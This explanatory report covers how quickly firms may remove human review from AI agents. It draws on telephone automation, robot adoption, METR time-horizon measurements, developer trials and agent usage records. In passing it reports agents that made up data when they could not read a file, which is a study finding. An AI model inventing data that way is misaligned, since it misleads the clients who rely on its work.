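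The early switches were not good enough for large cities, and when AT&T tested them in the early 1900s, it found no worthwhile savings. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. To replace operators, AT&T needed new telephones, new directories, a way to dial the names of exchanges and a campaign to teach customers to dial. After a city switched to dial, the number of operators there fell by nearly half, while the number of clerks and mechanics grew.

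Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how partial automation can cost more than none. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a call costs $1 to handle before any savings. A machine that connects calls saves 10 cents, and machines for the surrounding tasks save another 10. Using the same method throughout, whether by hand or by machine, saves 15 cents because the parts fit together. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, the costs per call are:

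- 85 cents if people do everything;
- 90 cents if a machine connects the calls and people do the rest;
- 65 cents if machines do everything.

A company that tested only the mechanical switch would find that the switch lost money, even though full automation would save 20 cents a call. A trial of an AI agent could have the same result. If the agent settles insurance claims in seconds but the accounts department still needs a form that only the former claims clerk could fill in, the trial may fail however good the agent is.

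Dial service went to big cities first because manual switching became much harder as networks grew. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n*−1)/2 possible connections, which is over a billion for 45,000 subscribers. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500.

Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T, a regulated monopoly, was slow because it lacked rivals. They cite evidence that cement plants with more competitors are less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns, because a plant with a smaller market share has fewer sales over which to recover the cost. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. However, state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither comparison shows what competition would have done.

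Small independent companies used Strowger's switch well before AT&T, which was studying their exchanges by 1904. Many of these companies served rural areas, where they couldn't easily staff a switchboard all night. They may have adopted the switch earlier because they needed it more, or because they had less to reorganise. Either reason could have applied without competition from AT&T.

### Adoption across countries

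New technologies now reach most countries much sooner than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag was over a century for steamships and under ten years for the internet.

These lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that gaps in arrival between rich and poor countries had narrowed while gaps in intensity of use had widened. The trend toward shorter lags therefore supports the "already here" half of the usual reply, but doesn't show that use will even out afterwards.

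### How strongly markets select

Firms in the same trade differ widely in productivity, which would be unlikely if competition quickly removed the inefficient ones. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reports that within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th.

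These differences also persist from year to year. In studies that Syverson reviews, 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or shortfall carries over to the next year, which leaves 8% to 33% after five years. Individual plants therefore change places, but the industry always has laggards. A firm that keeps human reviewers and spends 10% more than its rivals could survive for a long time, since firms with much bigger disadvantages do.

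Part of the measured gap may come from differences in prices or in the quality of workers and equipment. Selection is also stronger in some markets than in others. In earlier work on ready-mixed concrete, which trucks can't carry far before it hardens, Syverson found fewer inefficient plants in areas with dense demand, where builders can choose between several suppliers. Selection was very strong in American retail, where Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that almost all productivity growth during the 1990s came from productive new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed.

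This evidence suggests that selection favours agents most strongly where customers can easily change supplier and new firms can open quickly. Online translation fits that description much better than hospital care.

### Robots in Spanish and French factories

Studies of industrial robots measure selection more directly, because they follow both the firms that automated and their rivals. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka used records of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years. They also employed about 10% more people, even though wages made up a smaller share of their costs. Firms without robots lost jobs, and work moved to the adopters.

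Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found a similar pattern in France. When the share of a firm's competitors using robots rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by about 2.5%. The competition argument predicts this kind of loss for firms that keep the human step. Adopters hired more people, but total employment in their industries fell.

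The French figures also show that a survey giving every firm equal weight can understate how far a technology has spread. Only 598 of the 55,390 manufacturers, about 1%, bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms had 20% of the industry's workers and output.

The gains are too small for adopters' growth alone to transform an industry quickly. If adopters with 5% of a market increase their output by 25% while everyone else's stays the same, their share rises to just over 6%. For robots to reach half the market within a few years, most firms would have to buy them, as Iowa's farmers bought seed.

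In both countries, the adopters were already larger and more productive before they bought robots, and a firm that expects to grow has more reason to buy them. The Spanish study adjusts for such differences, but it can't account for everything managers know about next year's orders, so some of the rivals' losses may come from the adopters' better products or management rather than their robots.

### Firms that have adopted AI

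The best evidence that AI can at first hurt a firm's performance comes from US manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that firms that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable in the short run. The simple estimate was a productivity loss of about 1.3 percentage points. Correcting for which firms choose to adopt raised the estimate to about 60 points, which is too large to be believable for a typical firm, though both estimates show a loss. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

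Older firms suffered most of the early losses. About a third of their losses came from giving up established management practices, which is consistent with the telephone model, where changing one part of a system makes it work less well with the rest. The finding of later growth is less certain because it covers only firms that survived. If some adopters went bankrupt during the bad years, counting only the survivors makes AI look like a safer investment than it was.

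The early loss complicates the argument that competition causes adoption. A firm with thin margins and aggressive rivals may be unable to afford two bad years, even if the third would make up for them. Strong competition could therefore slow adoption among established firms, while start-ups, which have no old system to disrupt, take their customers. The industry might move toward AI even if few of its original firms ever adopt it successfully.

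Results for adopters look better in Europe. *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 12,000 firms, estimates that AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with no sign of job losses in the short run. Medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit, and gains were larger at firms that also invested in software, data and training. These findings are compatible with the American ones if much of the AI in European firms was used for office work and disrupted little else, while the AI in American firms changed production lines.

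Effects on individual workers have been harder to find. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbots had not measurably changed either, and the data ruled out average effects above 2%. Most of these workers used a tool that left every decision to them. None of the three datasets separates AI that acts from AI that advises, so they can't show whether a firm gains by removing human approval.

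### Do firms adopt because their rivals have?

If competition causes adoption, a firm should become more likely to adopt a technology as more of its rivals use it. Edwin Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, found this pattern in 12 innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Firms were also more likely to adopt an innovation if it was more profitable, and less likely if it required a large investment. The time it took for half the major firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

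Mansfield's pattern could also arise without competitive pressure. If a machine becomes cheaper every year, firms will buy it one after another, and each purchase after the first will follow one by a competitor. Managers may also imitate a competitor because its experience shows them that the machine works, rather than because they fear losing business.

Cash machines are a closer parallel to agents because they check an account and pay out money without a teller's approval. In *Rival Precedence and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption* (1987), Timothy Hannan and John McDowell found that American banks in the 1970s were more likely to install the machines after local rivals had. Comparing local markets helps rule out price as the explanation, since a machine's price was much the same everywhere. However, strong customer demand in a town could still have led all its banks to install machines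 at about the same time.

Another way to isolate the effect of competition is to find a case where it rose for outside reasons. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, studied the growth of Chinese imports into Europe. Firms that faced more of these imports invested more in information technology, and jobs also moved toward firms that were already technologically advanced. The two effects were about equal and together accounted for 14% of Europe's technological upgrading from 2000 to 2007. Other economists have since disputed the study's results on patents. If the 14% is about right, competition from China sped up the upgrading, but most of it had other causes.

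McElheran, Aldasoro and their colleagues compared firms that use AI with firms that don't. They didn't estimate whether one firm's purchase leads its rivals to buy. It may not, since a German petrol station lost no margin when only its competitor had pricing software.

### How agents differ from seed, motors and switches

Much of the delay in the older cases was physical. Manufacturers had to wait for buildings to wear out, and AT&T had to rewire thousands of exchanges. A firm that wants an agent for office work usually already has the computers it needs, and the agent can write some of the software that connects it to the firm's records. A supplier that fits an agent into one dental practice's booking system can sell the same setup to thousands of other practices almost at once.

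The people around the agent still have to change what they do. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, contrasts agents with chatbots, which a worker can try without anyone's help. An agent that negotiates purchases needs information from other departments, where some staff may prefer to hide it. Suppliers need to know that the agent represents the firm. If two agents draft a 20,000-page contract, someone has to decide whether a manager who can't read it should be liable for signing it. Bryan expects the benefits to lag behind agents' technical abilities, "perhaps by many years". He compares agents with the tractor, which needed new ploughs, wheels of adjustable width, grain silos and mechanics before it transformed farming.

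Like a telephone operator, a human reviewer may do more than the task being automated. A clerk who approves refunds may also notice that one product keeps breaking, calm an angry customer or train a new colleague. A firm that counts only the approvals will overestimate what it saves by removing the clerk. If it discovers this in a trial, it may keep the clerk until it finds other ways to do the rest of the job.

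Historical cases are weaker evidence about the shift from AI that advises to AI that acts than about the speed of adoption. Hybrid seed and electric motors never had an advisory version. Telephone switches and cash machines replaced people, but engineers had decided beforehand exactly what those machines would do, so a bank didn't need to trust a cash machine's judgement in unforeseen situations.

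Agents are also improving faster than most earlier technologies did, which could delay adoption as well as speed it up. Suppose that reorganising a department around an agent costs $1 million and saves $600,000 a year. If the arrangement lasts five years, the firm gains $2 million. If a much better agent makes it obsolete after one year and requires a different arrangement, the firm loses $400,000 and would have done better to wait. A firm that reorganises around this year's agent cannot count on the arrangement lasting for decades, as AT&T's managers could with a dial exchange.

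## Experiments: can agents do the work without a person

A full test of whether firms can drop the human step would give the same jobs to an agent, to a person, and to a person with AI, then compare the results and the costs. Few experiments do all of this, and many measure only how often an agent succeeds alone. That success rate is still useful, because a firm is unlikely to stop checking an agent that fails at half its jobs.

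### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates agents by the length of task they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the agent succeeds in half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

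A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval: 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The longest task in its original collection took people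 about 16 hours, so the collection had few tasks that a stronger model would fail.

METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recently about every four. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

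The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short, however, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doublings may also not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

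### What a higher success rate does to the horizon

A firm that wants an agent to work unchecked usually needs it to succeed far more than half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate the cost of this in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, *h*. The longest task it can finish with probability *p* is

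$$t = h\,\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

With *h* at 16 hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 5 hours |
| 90% | about 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | about 14 minutes |

The measured 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes is about two hours shorter than the formula predicts. The gap could be measurement error, since the formula gives the measured value if the true 50% horizon is 9.6 hours, which is inside METR's interval. If the gap is real, the agent fails at more of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones than a constant error rate implies.

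One possible reason is that the tasks differ in kind as well as in length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Another possible reason is that most errors occur early in a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the error behind each of 95 failed runs and found that it typically occurred 18% of the way through. The figure is tentative because an AI model did the tracing.

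METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The kind of curve METR uses, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, would reach 99% at about 4 minutes. Both this and the 14-minute figure are extrapolations, but both imply that the tasks such an agent could do almost without fail are far shorter than the headline figure suggests.

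Many businesses need something close to that last figure because errors build up. Suppose an insurance claim goes through ten steps, and agents do them all with nobody checking. If the agents get each step right 80% of the time, only 11% of claims come out entirely right. At 99% per step, 90% do. Even then, a firm with 1,000 claims a day would mishandle about 100. By the break-even rule, it would keep its reviewers if those mistakes cost more than the reviews.

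A much lower success rate is enough where checking is easy. A programmer can run automatic tests on an agent's code, discard it if it fails and let the agent try again. If the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded half the time would succeed at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice, since GPT-5 failed at some tasks on every attempt. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks will be years or even decades, while the 90% horizon will be more like hours or days.

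These numbers give a rough idea of how long some trades might lag behind others. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50%. If they double every four months, a 99% horizon of 14 minutes will reach 16 hours in about two years, and one of 4 minutes in about two and a half.

### METR's trials with software developers

Agents have to compete with people who use AI, so experiments on those people are needed too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19%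 longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

These were difficult conditions for AI. The developers had a detailed knowledge of their code that the AI lacked, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they spent time reading and correcting work that they then threw away. The result is weak evidence about beginners or new projects. It is better evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them, which is a reason to distrust surveys that rely on their estimates.

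METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the 18% as a finding, because METR called the data only very weak evidence for the size of any improvement.

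The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld some tasks from the study. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off for reasons unrelated to AI.

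Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. AI then saves 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds half of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only 80 tasks and measures a saving of 10 hours, or 12.5%. The estimate falls even though AI is as useful as before. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups of roughly 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

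The refusals show that developers value AI highly, but not how productive it makes them. Developers in the first trial believed AI was saving them time when it wasn't. Neither trial tested agents working without a person. If anything, a developer who works faster with AI is harder for an unsupervised agent to beat, unless the developer spends most of the remaining time checking the AI's work.

### Agents, people and both together

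In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report that the combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Adding AI helped where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better.

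This can happen even if the person catches mistakes. If an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer corrects five of its errors but also overrules ten of its correct answers, only 85 end up right.

The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so nearly all used systems much weaker than today's. Most also involved a single decision, such as whether a review was fake, and combinations of people and AI did worst on those. In the few experiments where people and AI created something, such as a text or an image, working together tended to help. The study is therefore good evidence that a human check does not always help, but it is weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

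In more recent experiments, agents come closer to doing a job. Zora Wang and colleagues, in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), gave 48 professionals and several agents 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents took 88% less time and cost 90% to 96% less, but their work was worse, and some made up data when they couldn't read a file. Using them might suit a client who needs a rough draft, but it would be unwise for one who can't easily spot invented data.

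*Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, provides some of the best evidence that an agent can outperform a person in a real business. It covered about 70,000 people who applied for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruiter interviewed some applicants, and an AI voice agent that ran the whole conversation interviewed others. Those the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 18% more likely to start work, and more of them were still in the job a month later.

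Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups, using the interview and a test, so the agent took over only the slow, repetitive step of interviewing. This work suited the agent well because the interviews were numerous and followed a set guide, and a recruiter's later review limited the harm from a bad one. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the AI also chose whom to hire.

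### Paid and professional work

Results on longer professional jobs vary widely. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The typical project had taken 11.5 hours and earned $200. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Much stronger models have appeared since, so that figure is useful as a baseline for measuring progress but doesn't describe current agents.

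At the time, GPT-5 completed about half of METR's two-hour software tasks but did acceptable work on fewer than 2% of the freelance projects. The projects' length explains some of the difference, but the kind of work also matters. Many projects involve drawings, sound or three-dimensional models, which an agent can't check by running a program. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also covered fields other than software, including self-driving and computer use. METR found that time horizons differed greatly between fields but showed similar exponential growth. It expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

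Models look much better in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations. Professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. The tasks came with complete instructions and all the necessary files, whereas a freelancer's client often supplies neither, and part of the freelancer's job is working out what the client wants.

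GPT-5.2 did worse in a simulated online shop. For *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had models handle 150 customer-support tasks without human help. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed at about 40% of them. Weaker models put the wrong information into the shop's software, while stronger ones mostly failed at ordinary inference. GPT-5, for example, read a message from a customer who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, but didn't realise that this was a return. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the simulation, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that models still need training in such simulations.

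Research is a harder test of judgement. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way. Two cases are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be unusually hard to satisfy. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding that the tests models designed were of no use to its staff.

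This result partly supports the competition argument. A laboratory could already let such agents do all the programming without anyone approving each step, but it would still need a researcher to judge whether the outcome had any value.

### How much review an agent still needs

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human review an agent needs to reach a set reliability. The study tested 16 agents on 750 audits of hospital records. In a typical audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers above a chosen confidence level went through unchecked, and the rest went to a reviewer.

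If *c* is the share of answers that go through unchecked, *a* the share of those that are right, and $a_h$ the share of reviewed cases that end up right, overall reliability is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

The researchers assumed an $a_h$ of 90%, because no clinician reviewed the cases. They chose each agent's confidence level on half of the cases, with a margin for error, and tested it on the other half. The table shows how much review some of the agents needed for the researchers to be confident of at least 76% reliability.

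| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | Share needing review | Estimated reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and none separated good answers from bad ones well enough, so every case had to go to a reviewer. Across the 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well an agent's confidence sorted right answers from wrong ones. An agent can therefore get better at a job without getting better at recognising which cases to send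 to a reviewer.

With Opus 5, a hospital could skip 776 reviews in every 1,000 audits, but it would make about 61 more errors than if people reviewed everything. At $10 a review, the hospital would save $127 for each extra error, and an error such as a missed kidney injury could easily cost more than that.

When the target rose to 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of its cases, so the saving almost disappeared. No agent could exceed 90%, because the study assumed that reviewers were right only 90% of the time. Both limits depend on that assumption, so a hospital with better or worse reviewers would get different results. The study also covers only one kind of work, and most of its authors work for Scale AI, which sells evaluation services.

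Another AI system might be able to review an agent's work in place of a person. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate AI system that looked for such evidence could have caught many of these mistakes, though the researchers judged this from the records and didn't run the checks. If such checks work, a firm could drop human review well before the agent doing the job is reliable enough to go unchecked.

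### From tests to firms

Success in a test usually overstates what an agent can do in a firm. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and can't be scored that way. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the quality of the whole result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart would lead one to expect, and that the gap is growing. Tests also rarely include customers who try to cheat the agent, which a refund agent would face in practice.

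Tests can also understate an agent's value. A company can give an agent its manuals and past cases, which most tests leave out, and can choose which jobs the agent does. An agent that always succeeds at a third of the tasks and always fails at another third has a poor average, but a firm that can tell these tasks apart can assign the agent the ones it completes and keep people on the ones it fails. Many businesses don't know this in advance, and stated confidence helped only modestly in the hospital audits.

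A firm can test whether an agent can work without a person by running it on past cases where the firm knows the right answers, and counting the errors by type of case. This is easy for a company with 10,000 settled refund claims but much harder for an architect with 12 finished buildings, no two alike.

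## Usage records: how much autonomy deployed agents are given

Companies that sell agents can see how long the agents work before a person steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of the company's usage records. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers could follow whole sessions in this set, but nearly all of the work is programming. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. It covers thousands of customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, but the researchers couldn't link the actions into sessions. For privacy reasons, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

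### How long Claude Code works alone

The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds throughout the study, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who gives the agent 50 instructions each working day would see a turn that long about once a month.

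Anthropic suggests that the median turn length stayed flat because cautious new users kept arriving. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. The new users may explain this drop, but people may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, the January peak partly reflects what people let an agent do when mistakes have minor consequences.

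Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. If a faster model finishes a 40-minute job in 20 minutes, the turn is half as long, although the user has delegated just as much. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more informative. Between August and December 2025, staff went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled.

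At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for less experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong. But people who dislike handing over control may stop using Claude Code before they reach 750 sessions, which could explain part of the difference.

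In the sample of customers' own agents, Claude detected signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. These figures could be too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, or too low, because it had no access to reviews that a customer's staff carried out later.

Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sampling method somewhat exaggerates software's lead, since a coding agent may edit files 100 times to do one job, while an agent issuing a refund makes a single payment.

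### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason it gives is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out, so better models can't fully explain the growth. It also points out that the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, while METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

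Anthropic warns that these numbers aren't directly comparable, because five hours is how long a person would need and 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so the longest turns might already be close to the model's limit. And few users would leave an agent alone with work it gets wrong half the time. The smooth growth is better evidence, but steady improvements to the product could also have produced it.

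If the gap is real, it matters why people leave autonomy unused. If they haven't learned what the agent can do, or find the settings awkward, autonomy could rise quickly without a better model. If they hold back because the harm from mistakes would outweigh the time saved, autonomy should rise only as error rates fall. Developers can also leave a gap on purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not rise with capability. A developer who limits autonomy may still lose customers to a less restricted product.

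Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding an overhang, because it charges many customers by usage and earns more if they let agents run for longer. In its study, it also advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Outsiders can't check the records, although Anthropic did report the fall after mid-January, which weakens its headline finding.

### The limits that builders set

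Builders of agents in other industries report much tighter limits. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The main results cover 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 builders who answered the question about autonomy, 68% said their system took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A later edition presented at a 2026 conference uses the same 2025 answers, so it can't show whether the limits have loosened since.

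In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps doctors' offices get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in live computer systems and recommends repairs, which engineers carry out. It is a tool, although its builders call it an agent. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

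The teams mostly gave reliability as their reason for limiting autonomy. Research prototypes in the same survey ran for many more steps, so builders know how to make more autonomous systems but choose not to deploy them. This suggests that they hold back much of the available autonomy out of caution about errors.

The study also counts against the idea that the need for speed forces companies to remove human checks. Two-thirds of the builders said their system could take minutes or longer to respond. Some interviewees said an agent that took minutes was still ten times faster than the people who did the work before. A human check that adds a few minutes would do little harm in such a business. Saving on wages matters more than speed, since 72% of the builders wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks.

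Pan and colleagues recruited many of their respondents through events for agent builders and their own professional networks. These respondents are probably more enthusiastic about agents than people at the average firm, which may therefore give its agents even less autonomy. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all agents.

Surveys of builders can look inconsistent with Anthropic's results because they count each system once, while Anthropic counts actions or turns. Suppose that nine systems take 10 steps per job before stopping for a person, one takes 500, and all ten do the same number of jobs. A survey would show that 90% of the systems stop after 10 steps, but the tenth system would account for 85% of the steps in a company's usage records.

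### How much AI does inside the laboratories

Programming is further along than other work, partly because programmers can test the result by running it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. For an outside estimate, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 170,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

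These shares don't show how much autonomy the AI had. Code counts as AI-written whether a programmer accepted it line by line or left the AI to write the whole program unattended. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring autonomy. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no person in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

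Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was rated level 3 or above, and none was rated level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index behind these figures from internal messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate the work.

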